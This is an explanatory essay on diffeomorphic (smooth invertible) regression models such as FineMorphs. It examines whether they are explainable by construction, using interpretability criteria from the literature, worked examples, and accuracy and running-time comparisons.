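# Smooth invertible models in regression and the claim that they are explainable by construction

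## Smooth invertible models and the claim made for them

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers, such as the strength of a concrete sample from its age and ingredients. A regression model is a function that takes inputs x1, x2 and so on and returns a prediction. Fitting the model means choosing the function so that its predictions are close to the known answers in a set of training examples. The simplest choice is an affine function, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. People can interpret such a model from its weights, because each weight is the amount the prediction changes when its input increases by one unit, whatever the starting values. However, many real relationships are curved, and an affine function cannot represent them accurately.

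A smooth invertible model passes its inputs through a chain of smooth, reversible maps and then applies an affine function. The maps straighten the relation between the data and the answer enough for the affine function to capture it. Each map is called a stage, and the final affine step is called the readout. A data point's internal coordinates are the numbers that represent it between two stages. Defenders of these models consider them explainable by construction, meaning that the model's own structure supplies a true explanation of its predictions, so nobody has to fit a second model afterwards to get one.

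### Maps, inverses and flows

An affine map takes a list of numbers x to Mx + b, where M is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. It can turn eight numbers into three or three into eight. Composing two maps means applying one and then the other. The inverse of a map takes each output back to the input it came from, and it exists only if no two inputs share an output. Squaring has no inverse on the real numbers because 3 and −3 both go to 9. A composition of invertible maps is also invertible, and its inverse undoes each map in turn, starting with the last.

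The Jacobian of a map at a point is the matrix of its partial derivatives there, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. Multiplying a small change in the inputs from that point by this matrix gives almost exactly the resulting change in the outputs.

A diffeomorphism, or smooth invertible map, is a one-to-one differentiable map of a space onto itself whose inverse is also differentiable. *FineMorphs* (Lohr and Younes, 2024), which describes a regression model that alternates affine maps with diffeomorphisms, also requires the derivatives to be continuous. Cubing is differentiable and one-to-one on the real numbers, but it is not a diffeomorphism because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. A diffeomorphism of the plane can be pictured as stretching, squeezing and bending a rubber sheet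 without tearing or folding it.

Composing simple diffeomorphisms can produce a complicated one. A normalising flow is an invertible model of this kind, which turns a complicated data distribution into a simple one so that one can compute probability densities. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) traces the term "normalizing flows" to a method that composed simple maps until the data looked like a sample from a normal distribution.

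As the number of maps in the chain grows and each map moves the points less, the chain approaches a continuous motion. Every place then has a velocity, and a data point starts at its input position x and follows the velocities for one unit of time. Its path satisfies the differential equation dy/dt = v(t, y) with y(0) = x, where v(t, y) is the velocity at place y and time t. The map from starting positions to final positions is the flow of the equation. If the velocities vary gently enough from place to place, only one path passes through any position at any given time, so two points never collide and reversing the velocities retraces each path. The usual condition, which *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) also gives, is that the velocity field be Lipschitz, meaning that the velocities at two places differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. For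 the flow to be differentiable as well as invertible, the field also needs continuous derivatives.

A computer follows the path in short straight steps. With N steps, each one is

new position = old position + (1/N) × velocity at the old position.

This is Euler's method, and Lohr and Younes use ten such steps in their baseline model. Each step must be small enough to be invertible. In an ordinary residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input, and nothing limits the size of that correction. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* gives a layer that computes x + 2·max(−x, 0), which is the absolute value of x. This layer folds the number line at zero and sends both 3 and −3 to 3. Heilenkötter (2025), in *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators*, uses residual networks that rule out such folds. In these networks, the correction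 changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the change in the input. Every layer then has an inverse, which the computer finds by repeating a short calculation until the result settles.

### An example in two dimensions

Take the function f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2². No affine function matches it, because of the square. The map

(x1, x2) → (x1 + x2², x2)

moves each point sideways by the square of its height and leaves the height alone. Call the new coordinates u and v. The readout returns u, which is an affine function of (u, v) with weights 1 and 0, and u equals f exactly. One smooth stage has made a curved relationship straight.

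The inverse is (u, v) → (u − v², v). The forward map takes (1, 2) to (1 + 4, 2) = (5, 2), and the readout gives the prediction 5. The inverse takes (5, 2) back to (5 − 4, 2) = (1, 2).

The Jacobian of the map has rows (1, 2·x2) and (0, 1), so at (1, 2) they are (1, 4) and (0, 1). Near that point, a small increase in x2 raises u by about four times as much. Moving from (1, 2) to (1, 2.1) should raise u by roughly 0.4, and the exact calculation shows u rising from 5 to 1 + 4.41 = 5.41.

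The same map is also a flow in which each point moves at constant velocity (x2², 0), so after one unit of time it has moved sideways by x2². The point (1, 2) travels at speed 4, passes (3, 2) at half time and arrives at (5, 2). Ten Euler steps, each moving the point by 0.4, end at the same place because the velocity doesn't change along the path. In a fitted model it usually does, so Euler steps only approximate the flow.

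### The claim and who makes it

The case for these models starts from a contrast with ordinary neural networks. Layers of an ordinary network can map different inputs to the same values, and those values don't show which input produced them or what information was lost. A smooth invertible model loses no information between stages, so an analyst can inspect a data point at any stage and run the maps backward to recover its input. Because the maps are smooth, a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change at every stage, which makes plots of the intermediate data useful. Only the readout discards information, and it is linear up to a constant, a kind of model people already know how to interpret.

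Lohr and Younes distinguish their regression model by its smooth, invertible transformations "with explicit control of the smoothness", which is a geometric property. Their experiments measure prediction error. They include pictures of data clouds changing shape, but don't test whether anyone learns something from them. Their model extends an earlier one for classification. Younes (2019), in *Diffeomorphic Learning*, recommended diffeomorphisms for their well-studied mathematical structure and their use in generating new data, and called high-dimensional ones "wild objects".

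The claim to interpretability tends to appear in passing, in a sentence of an introduction or literature review about the virtues of invertible networks in general. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2019) is an exception, since it uses the claim as the basis for a method of explaining a classifier. In *Tackling Ill-posedness of Reversible Image Conversion with Well-posed Invertible Network*, Huang and Huang (2025) write that exact, near-lossless transformation enhances the "robustness and interpretability" of invertible networks, but give neither an argument nor a citation at that point. They list hiding one image inside another, rescaling images and reversibly removing colour as evaluation tasks. Success at these tasks means recovering the picture, which an entirely opaque network could also do.

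Heilenkötter's version of the claim is narrower and easier to defend. He studies inverse problems, where the aim is to reconstruct a hidden quantity from an indirect and noisy measurement, as in medical imaging. A single invertible network approximates the measurement process when run forwards and reconstructs the hidden quantity when run backwards. Interpretability here means that each direction helps to make sense of the other. If the physics of the measurement is known, one can compare the network's forward map with it and see where they differ. He reports errors in both directions for experiments on a two-dimensional toy problem. The argument applies to a regression only where there is an independent account of the relationship to compare with the fitted model.

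*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, gives a different reason. It cites five earlier publications for the view that the formalism of invertible models "allows for better interpretability", and adds that a change on the output side corresponds to one unique change on the input side. In the example, this is true of the full internal coordinates. Moving (5, 2) to (6, 2) corresponds only to moving (1, 2) to (2, 2). It is not true of the prediction alone, since many changes to the input would raise the prediction from 5 to 6.

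The most concrete argument comes from Gerdes and Cheng (2026), in *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows*. Each layer of their radial flow has a centre and stretches or compresses the space towards or away from it. In the basic version, every point stays on its original ray from that centre. They call this action "geometrically intuitive", and for one layer it is. But that is because the layer is simple, since many invertible layers can't be pictured this way. They measure how closely the flow matches a target distribution. On a spiral in the plane, they tried between 5 and 40 centres, with up to 32 scalar maps stacked at each, and the fit improved as the number of centres grew. The better-fitting model is therefore also harder to understand, because the reader has to follow dozens of stretches in succession, each acting on the result of those before it.

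### Three properties in one claim

The claim runs together three properties: every stage is invertible, the whole predictor is invertible, and a person can understand the predictor.

Whether every stage of a model is invertible depends mostly on the architecture, and one can often check this from the model's specification. Some models built around diffeomorphisms have a stage that is not invertible. The affine modules of FineMorphs, for example, can change the number of coordinates, and for a data set with 90 inputs Lohr and Younes set the first module to reduce the 90 coordinates to ten. That module maps some different inputs to the same point before the first diffeomorphism acts on them.

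The whole predictor is almost never invertible, because a continuous function that turns two or more inputs into one number must give some different inputs the same prediction. In the example, (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−4, 3) all yield 5, as does every other point on the parabola x1 = 5 − x2², which is the level set of that prediction. An analyst who sees only the 5 cannot tell which point was the input, because the readout discarded the coordinate v = 2, where the stage had kept that information.

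A network can run backwards from end to end only if it has as many outputs as inputs. *VINA* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add extra entries to the output. In the example, the network would return (5, 2) instead of 5. A common variant fills the extra entries with random numbers when the network runs backwards, but Huang and Huang point out that this makes the reconstruction uncertain. *BFHD* (2026), a method for translating between two clinical assessments, has an exactly invertible network at its core, but a gating step then acts on the output, and the overall mapping is "intentionally non-invertible". A model that contains an invertible network is therefore not necessarily invertible itself.

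A smooth, invertible stage can still be hard to understand. If we replace x2² in the example with g(x2), where g is any differentiable function, perhaps a neural network with a million weights, the stage becomes (x1, x2) → (x1 + g(x2), x2). Its inverse is (u, v) → (u − g(v), v), which is as easy to compute as before because it uses g itself, not the inverse of g. This is a simple coupling layer, an invertible layer that leaves part of the input unchanged and uses it to scale and shift the rest. *VINA* notes that the networks inside such a layer need not be invertible themselves. People can follow the original example because they know what squaring does. If g were the million-weight network, the stage would be just as smooth and reversible, but nobody could say what g does to x2 without plotting it, and with more than a few inputs even a plot would not be enough.

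Younes makes a related point when he defends the accuracy of his method. With one dummy dimension, an extra input coordinate that gives the maps room to move the data, the model "can represent essentially any function of the data", so the restriction to diffeomorphisms barely reduces its accuracy. But because the restriction excludes hardly any function, however complicated, it also does little to make the model explainable.

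Judging the claim for a real model therefore takes several checks:

- Decide what "explainable by construction" has to mean for a regression, so that a model could fail to qualify.
- Follow how the model is built and what its stages show.
- Work out what invertibility and smoothness guarantee, and under which conditions.
- Find out whether the stages are unique, or whether another chain could give the same predictions through different internal coordinates.
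- Run the inverse on a single prediction and see whether the explanation it yields is true of the model.
- Compare the model with normalising flows and other invertible networks, whose makers want invertibility for other reasons.
- See whether transforming the response, instead of the inputs, would do the job with less machinery.
- Test the explanations on people, and against regressions that they can read directly.

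## Deciding what "explainable by construction" must mean for a regression

In the conclusion of *FineMorphs*, Lohr and Younes write that their models, even the more complex versions, offer "an important degree of explainability and interpretability" because each diffeomorphic module transforms the data smoothly and invertibly. Every diffeomorphism has those two properties by definition. If they were enough, every model built only from diffeomorphisms and a readout would count as explainable, however many stages it had and whatever they did to the data. To be useful, a requirement must exclude some of these models.

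A linear model with two inputs gives a standard of comparison. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat as

rent in euros = 300 + 10 × area in square metres − 20 × distance from the centre in kilometres.

For a flat of 70 square metres, 5 kilometres out, the prediction is 300 + 700 − 100 = 900 euros. Almost anyone can explain that figure from the formula.

### Three senses of transparency

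In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often called a kind of model interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated transparency, which is knowing how a model works, from explanations produced afterwards, and he distinguished three senses of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The rent model qualifies because each prediction needs only two multiplications. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton denies that linear models and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A flow computed in ten Euler steps needs ten evaluations of a velocity field for every prediction, and few people could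 do that by hand for a fitted model.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The 10 in the rent model, for example, is a price in euros per square metre. Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The internal coordinates of a smooth invertible model would need meanings too, and invertibility doesn't supply any.

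Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton notes that one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, while deep learning offers no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, keeps his three terms but defines algorithmic transparency as being able to inspect the mathematical process from input to output. A smooth invertible model meets this weaker definition, but so does any neural network with published weights. Lipton's definition is more useful for a chain of stages because it raises the question of whether a second training run would produce the same chain.

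### Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticizes explaining a complicated model by fitting a second, simpler one to it. The second model can't agree with the original everywhere, or it could replace the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, 10% of its explanations are wrong. Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

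An inherently interpretable model avoids this gap because its explanation describes what the model computes. Rudin says such a model can have no single definition. Usually its designers restrict its form so that it is useful to someone or respects domain knowledge, for instance by requiring that the prediction never fall as a certain input rises. Diffeomorphic stages also restrict a model's form, but only loosely, given what Younes says about the dummy dimension.

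Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. In her comparison, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. By that standard, the makers of a smooth invertible model would have to compare it with regressions that people can read directly.

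Authors use different vocabulary. Rudin calls these models interpretable and associates "explainable" with the second-model approach. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. One of their examples is a flow-based surrogate, a fast substitute for an existing physics model. They consider its inner workings opaque but still call it explainable if physicists understand its range of validity and its failures through the physics it imitates. That explanation comes from outside the surrogate, so the surrogate isn't explainable by construction.

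### A criterion for parts and combinations

Rudin leaves open how to decide whether a particular model qualifies. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. By their test, a model is explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, understandable to the audience and suited to the purpose. "Each extra square metre adds 10 euros" explains the rent model to a tenant comparing flats, but it doesn't show whether rents in the city really behave that way. Merry and colleagues accept that a model "can be inherently explainable but wrong".

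To apply the test, an analyst draws the model as a graph of inputs and operations, with arrows for the numbers that pass between them, and divides the graph into parts. The analyst then annotates each part with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis. The evidence may be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing what changes, as long as the audience accepts that kind of evidence. A patient can then use a hypothesis even if only a statistician can check the evidence for it.

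A complete explanation needs both structural coverage, where annotations cover every node of the graph, and compositional coverage, where further annotations explain how the parts combine, up to an annotation of the whole model. Suppose one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Even if both annotations are correct, the reader doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or makes the effect of one depend on the other.

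Merry and colleagues use this requirement to explain why a linear regression with 10,000 inputs is usually not explainable. Each coefficient is easy to annotate, but unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups, the combination can only be described as a sum of 10,000 contributions. That description satisfies the formal rules for a composition annotation and fails only because the audience learns nothing from it.

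An equally empty description of a chain of diffeomorphisms is that every stage is smooth and invertible, and that the model applies the stages in order before an affine readout. This is true and covers every part and every combination, but it is equally true of any other model of the same kind. To pass the test, the analyst has to say what each stage does to the data and what the stages achieve together. For the function x1 + x2², one sentence is enough: the stage shifts each point horizontally by the square of its height, and the readout returns the new horizontal position.

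Merry and colleagues also argue that dense neural networks fail the test because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and nothing marks where a meaningful part begins or ends. A smooth invertible model with few stages has an advantage here over an ordinary dense network, because an analyst can plot the data between stages, although every coordinate may still influence every other within a stage. Merry and colleagues give a much weaker argument when they count the possible sets of connections to search. A network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, such sets, but a linear regression with 336 inputs has just as many and nobody needs to search them.

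Merry and colleagues call a model explainable if a complete explanation exists, and explained to the extent that someone has produced and verified one. They describe their test as sufficient but not necessary, although their formal definition of inherent explainability uses "iff" ("if and only if"), which would make it both. On that description, an analyst who tries and fails to annotate a diffeomorphic regression has not proved it unexplainable. But they put the burden of proof on the model's creator, who would still have no grounds for claiming that it is explainable.

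### The cardiovascular example

Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event within five years. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients. PREDICT is a Cox proportional hazards model, a regression that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a risk. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms, which let one predictor's effect depend on another, and it uses separate weights for women and men. The explanation consists of 12 annotations for the predictors, 4 for groups of predictors (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatment) and 1 for the whole model.

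The hypothesis about age is that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8% in relative terms. For women, the evidence is the coefficient, 0.0756, because e^0.0756 is about 1.078. In the annotation for the whole model, the four groups add up to a score η, and a woman's risk is 1 − 0.9832^(e^η). A clinician can follow each step with a calculator. For example, a woman at the reference level of every predictor has a score of zero and a risk of about 1.7%. If she smokes, the rate of events rises by a factor of 1.86, and the formula gives a risk of about 3.1%.

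The same clinician could find mistakes in the annotations. In the smoking annotation, former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the ratios given as evidence are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, or 8–9% higher. In the diabetes annotation, the disease multiplies the rate of events by about 2.04 for a woman of 40, but the coefficients printed with it give e^(0.544 + 0.0223 × 16.1), or about 2.47, where 16.1 is how many years younger she is than the average woman in the data. AI tools drafted these annotations, and Merry and colleagues checked them by hand.

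PREDICT is explainable despite the errors, because the corrected statements are easy to write, but it has not been explained until they replace the printed ones. The errors also show why each claim needs evidence beside it. If the only annotation for a diffeomorphic stage is that it "untangles the data", the reader has nothing to recompute.

### Explanations that produce the prediction

An accurate description of a model may not describe how the model produced its prediction. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) therefore require explanatory alignment, which means that the explanation itself must produce the prediction. They write the prediction as y = g(π, z), where z is a list of features that the reader fully understands, π is a list of scores for those features, and g is a simple, ideally linear, function. The model must compute the scores first and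 use them directly to obtain the prediction. In the rent model, z consists of area and distance, π consists of 10 and −20, and g multiplies each feature by its score and adds the products to 300.

Lobet and Chiaromonte raise two caveats about models that are explainable by design. Such a model may compute its explanation alongside the prediction instead of using it to make the prediction, and the explanation is then no more trustworthy than one fitted afterwards. Other models compute the explanatory scores first, but so much computation separates the scores from the prediction that their contribution is hard to see. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, describe a similar disappointment with explanations based on attention, the weights with which some neural networks combine parts of their input. Several later studies criticised these explanations as unfaithful to what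 the networks computed.

The readout of a smooth invertible model meets the demand for directness because it computes the prediction as a weighted sum of internal coordinates plus a constant. Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that the last layer of an ordinary neural network usually does the same, and that the difficulty is knowing what its features mean. For x1 + x2² at the point (1, 2), the aligned explanation is that the prediction is 5 because the internal coordinate u is 5. To say anything about x1 and x2, an analyst has to go back through the stage.

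Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, reach a similar conclusion from a definition based on the user. They require that each concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, that the concepts determine the output, and that the user can reason about how the model combines the concepts. The internal coordinates of a diffeomorphic regression determine the output, but users have no agreed meaning for them.

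Alignment doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Lobet and Chiaromonte built networks that compute new coefficients for each input and multiply them by the input's features. They trained one version, with a poorly chosen component for producing the coefficients, to detect triangles in synthetic images. Its predictions were accurate, but the coefficients looked random. Coefficients that change with the input are also easy to misread. The function x1 + x2² has this form, with coefficients 1 and x2. At (1, 2) the coefficients are 1 and 2, and the contributions 1 and 4 add up to the prediction of 5. But increasing x2 by one raises the prediction by 5, even though the coefficient of x2 is 2.

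*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes a requirement that catches this mistake. An explanation must predict the effect of a change to the input, within a stated tolerance, before anyone runs the model on the changed input. The changes must be of a kind covered in the model's training. The paper's definition also requires that the variables in the explanation take part in the computation, that people have accurate descriptions of them, and that they account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported. It doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model.

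Their subject is language models, but the requirement carries over easily to regression. In the rent model, moving a flat 2 kilometres further out should lower the prediction by 40 euros, and it does exactly that. For x1 + x2² at (1, 2), the slope of 4 in x2 predicts the effect of small steps well, as the Jacobian calculation showed. But when x2 increases by one, the slope predicts a rise of 4, while the true rise is 5. An explanation based on slopes should therefore state how large a change it covers.

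### What regression adds

Many explanation methods come from classification, where the boundary between classes provides a natural contrast to explain, such as why a model predicts "cat" rather than "no cat". Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a regression has no such boundary, so the size and direction of its response matter. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) describe in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* what an explanation of a regression therefore needs.

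A regression's explanation should use the same unit as its prediction. If the model predicts rent in euros, each input should receive a contribution in euros, and the contributions should add up to the amount being explained. Letzgus (2024), in *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, calls this property completeness and applies it to models of the power output of wind turbines. Slopes alone don't have this property, because 10 euros per square metre and −20 euros per kilometre can't be added.

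The explanation also needs a reference value. A tenant who asks why the rent is 900 euros may want to know why it isn't 600, the predicted rent of their present flat. For a linear model, Letzgus and colleagues multiply each weight by the difference between the input and its reference:

contribution of input i = w_i × (x_i − reference x_i).

If the present flat has 50 square metres and lies 10 kilometres out, the extra area contributes 10 × 20 = 200 euros and the shorter distance contributes −20 × (−5) = 100 euros. Together they account for the difference of 300 euros.

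The reference value of 600 euros doesn't settle the explanation by itself, because many different flats have that predicted rent:

| Reference flat, predicted rent 600 euros | Due to area | Due to distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m², 10 km out | 200 euros | 100 euros | 300 euros |
| 40 m², 5 km out | 300 euros | 0 euros | 300 euros |
| 60 m², 15 km out | 100 euros | 200 euros | 300 euros |

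All three explanations are true of the model, but they answer different questions. Letzgus and colleagues warn that picking one reference point can bias an explanation, and that averaging over many reduces the bias but takes more computation. Even the simplest regression has this ambiguity, so a smooth invertible model has it too, and its explanations need a stated reference point.

When inputs interact, their contributions also depend on the rule for dividing credit. Letzgus and colleagues describe an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. If the 1,100 bid comes first, it accounts for the whole price, but if the 900 bid comes first, it accounts for 900 and the higher bid adds 200. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders, giving 650 to the higher bidder and 450 to the lower. If the seller instead asks why the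 price exceeds 1,000, the higher bidder gets all the credit for the extra 100. *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) extends this approach so that users can ask about a chosen range of predictions.

Adding up correctly is only a minimum requirement. Letzgus and colleagues point out that anyone can rescale scores to get the right total without making them true. Accurate predictions don't guarantee true explanations either. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, and it reproduced almost all the variation in the test data (R² = 0.9999). Because they knew the equations, they could calculate how strongly the outcome depends on each variable. The network's sensitivities could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best.

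### A checklist for a real model

- Name the audience, the purpose and the question that the explanation should answer.
- For each input, stage and readout weight, state what it means or does, and give evidence that the audience can check.
- Explain how the stages combine, in a statement that would not be equally true of every model with the same architecture.
- Check that the quantities in the explanation produce the prediction directly, and that the reader knows what they stand for.
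- Use the explanation to predict the effect of a change in the inputs, then run the model and compare. State the tolerance and the range of changes.
- State the reference point, give contributions in the unit of the answer and make sure that they add up to the difference.
- Train the model again and see whether the explanation stays the same.

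## Building a diffeomorphic regression and reading its stages

Diffeomorphic regression grew out of shape analysis, which compares two shapes by finding the smallest deformation that turns one into the other. To match one brain scan to another, for example, an algorithm looks for a velocity field whose flow carries the first image onto the second. *A Framework for Joint Affine and Diffeomorphic Image Registration* (2026) gives the standard rule that each point in the deforming image has the brightness of the point in the original image that the flow carried there.

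Younes extended this method from two or three spatial dimensions to data sets with one dimension for each input. His classifier moves all the training points together until flat boundaries can separate the classes, then applies logistic regression, a linear method for predicting class probabilities. In one synthetic test, the classes were two rings in three dimensions, with seven more dimensions of noise. With 250 training examples per class, logistic regression misclassified 32.5% of test points in the original data and 2.3% after the deformation. The best of three neural networks trained on the original data misclassified 7.3%. Lohr and Younes then adapted the method to predict numbers instead of classes and allowed several deformations in a row.

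### From inputs to prediction

The FineMorphs predictor alternates affine maps A with diffeomorphisms φ:

prediction = A_m(φ_m(A_(m−1)( … φ_1(A_0(x)) … ))).

Lohr and Younes name each version after its sequence of modules, with A for affine and D for diffeomorphic. Ordinary linear regression is A. Their baseline is ADA, which has one diffeomorphism between two affine maps.

One of their test sets, Concrete, has eight inputs, namely the amounts of seven ingredients and the age of the sample. The answer is the strength in megapascals. The ADA model computes a prediction in five steps:

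1. It standardises each input by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. It then appends a dummy dimension, a ninth coordinate equal to zero. (During training, this coordinate holds small random numbers instead.)
2. The first affine stage multiplies the nine coordinates by a 9 × 9 matrix and adds nine constants. The result is the starting position z(0).
3. The flow moves the point in ten Euler steps to its final position z(1).
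4. The readout multiplies the nine final coordinates by nine weights, adds the products and adds a constant.
5. The model converts the result back to megapascals.

### What training minimises

Training looks for the affine maps and diffeomorphisms that minimise

deformation cost + λ × sum of squared matrix entries + (1/σ²) × sum of squared prediction errors.

The middle term is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights of the affine maps small. Lohr and Younes set λ to 1. The number σ determines how much the errors matter compared with the other two terms. Their algorithm estimates the noise in the training data, then starts with a large σ and lowers it until the training error falls below that estimate. Lowering σ further would bend the space to fit noise in the sample.

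The deformation cost is the smallest total energy of any motion that ends in the given diffeomorphism. Leaving every point in place costs nothing. To calculate the energy, one needs a formula for the velocity at any place x and time t:

v(t, x) = K(x, z_1(t)) a_1(t) + … + K(x, z_n(t)) a_n(t).

Here z_l(t) is the position of training point l at time t, and a_l(t) is an arrow attached to that point. The kernel K is a number that sets how strongly the arrow acts at x. Training adjusts the arrows. A new data point has no arrow and follows the motion that the training points generate.

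Restricting the velocity field to this formula does not exclude the best field, as Chukwuemeka and Mang (2026) explain in *Optimal Control of RKHS Diffeomorphic Flows for Classification and Generative Modeling*. The prediction errors depend on the velocity field only through the paths of the training points. Any velocity field splits into a kernel sum of this form and a remainder that is zero at every training point. Dropping the remainder leaves the training predictions unchanged and lowers the energy, so the best field has no remainder.

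The baseline kernel is

K = (1 + u + 0.4u² + u³/15) e^(−u), where u = distance / 0.5.

It equals 1 at distance zero, 0.69 at distance 1, 0.29 at distance 2 and 0.09 at distance 3. The energy at any instant is the sum of K(z_k, z_l) × (a_k · a_l) over all pairs of training points, including each point paired with itself.

This energy is low when a whole neighbourhood moves together and high when close neighbours are pulled apart. For example, if two training points are one unit apart, moving both at speed 1 in the same direction takes two arrows of length 0.59, and the energy is 1.18. Moving them at speed 1 in opposite directions takes arrows of length 3.28, because each point has to overcome the pull of the other, and the energy is 6.55. At half the distance, the energy for opposite motion is 21.6. Lohr and Younes use this energy to control the smoothness of the map.

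Training starts with every arrow set to zero and the matrices set at random, so the model is affine at first. The algorithm then runs the data through the model, works backward to find how each arrow and matrix entry affects the objective, adjusts them and repeats. Different settings can reach the same value of the objective, so the fitted stages may not be unique.

### Control points for large data sets

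Every training point acts on every other at each time step. Training on 90% of the Concrete data therefore involves 927², or about 860,000, pairs per step. Younes reported that fitting his classifier to 2,000 examples with 100 inputs took about a day on a laptop. Lohr and Younes's largest data set, Year, has 515,345 examples and would involve more than 200 billion pairs per step.

For Year, they therefore attached arrows to only 1,000 of the training examples, which they call control points. These points generate the velocity field, which also moves all the other examples. This reduces the number of pairs to about 464 million. The resulting map is still a diffeomorphism, but it may no longer be the one with the least deformation for the accuracy it achieves.

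Chukwuemeka and Mang measured the loss of accuracy for classification. On three of five synthetic problems, eight control points, about 3% of the training set, gave the same test accuracy as a full set of arrows. A fourth problem needed 32. On the fifth, accuracy levelled off at 99.2%, compared with 100% for the full model. Regression may not behave the same way, because it has to place each point at the right distance along the readout, whereas a classifier only has to put each point on the correct side of a boundary.

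### Accuracy and running time

Lohr and Younes tested ADA on nine data sets from the UCI machine learning repository. Most had 20 random splits, each with 90% of the examples for training and 10% for testing, but Protein had five splits and Year had one. They compared ADA with ridge regression, five densely connected neural networks with one to ten hidden layers, and two versions of neural differential equations, which are flows whose velocities come from a neural network. The table gives the average root-mean-square error on the test data, in the units of the quantity being predicted. For the neural methods, it shows the best version on each data set.

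| Data set | Examples | Inputs | Linear | Neural differential equation | Dense network | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 10.31 | 5.21 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Energy | 768 | 8 | 3.06 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Power | 9,568 | 4 | 4.61 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 3.39 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 9 | 5.21 | 4.08 | 3.70 | 3.24 |
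| Wine | 1,599 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Yacht | 308 | 6 | 8.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Year | 515,345 | 90 | 9.51 | not run | 8.96 | 8.88 |

ADA did better than the best dense network on most of these data sets but worse on Concrete and Energy. The comparison favours the dense networks in one respect, because the best of five was picked by test error. However, Lohr and Younes used mostly default settings for the dense networks and the same simple settings for ADA nearly everywhere, so a carefully tuned network might do better. They also collected results for tuned models from earlier publications. Among the methods tested on the same splits, they rank ADA first on Kin8nm, Naval, Power, Protein and Wine, though rounding in some published results leaves the Naval ranking uncertain.

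The gain over linear regression matters most to someone who wants an explanation, because they could have read a linear regression directly. ADA cuts the error by 53% on Concrete and 38% on Protein, but by only 9% on Wine and 7% on Year. On Wine and Year, the reader has to make sense of a deformation to get a small improvement.

ADA is also slow. An average run on Concrete took 3 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the most accurate dense network. Protein took almost four hours, compared with about eight minutes, and Year took more than 22 hours, compared with 67 minutes. These times understate the difference in computation, because ADA ran on a much more powerful graphics card than the networks. Linear regression took about a second on Year and less on every other dataset.

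Longer sequences can be more accurate. Lohr and Younes tried several on Airfoil, a data set with 1,503 examples and five inputs, using ten random splits. ADA had an error of 1.49, and the best dense network had 1.16. Four diffeomorphisms in a row, with kernel widths of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, brought the error down to 1.02. With the widths in the opposite order, it was 1.11. The extra time steps don't account for the gain, since a single diffeomorphism with 40 steps still had an error of 1.40.

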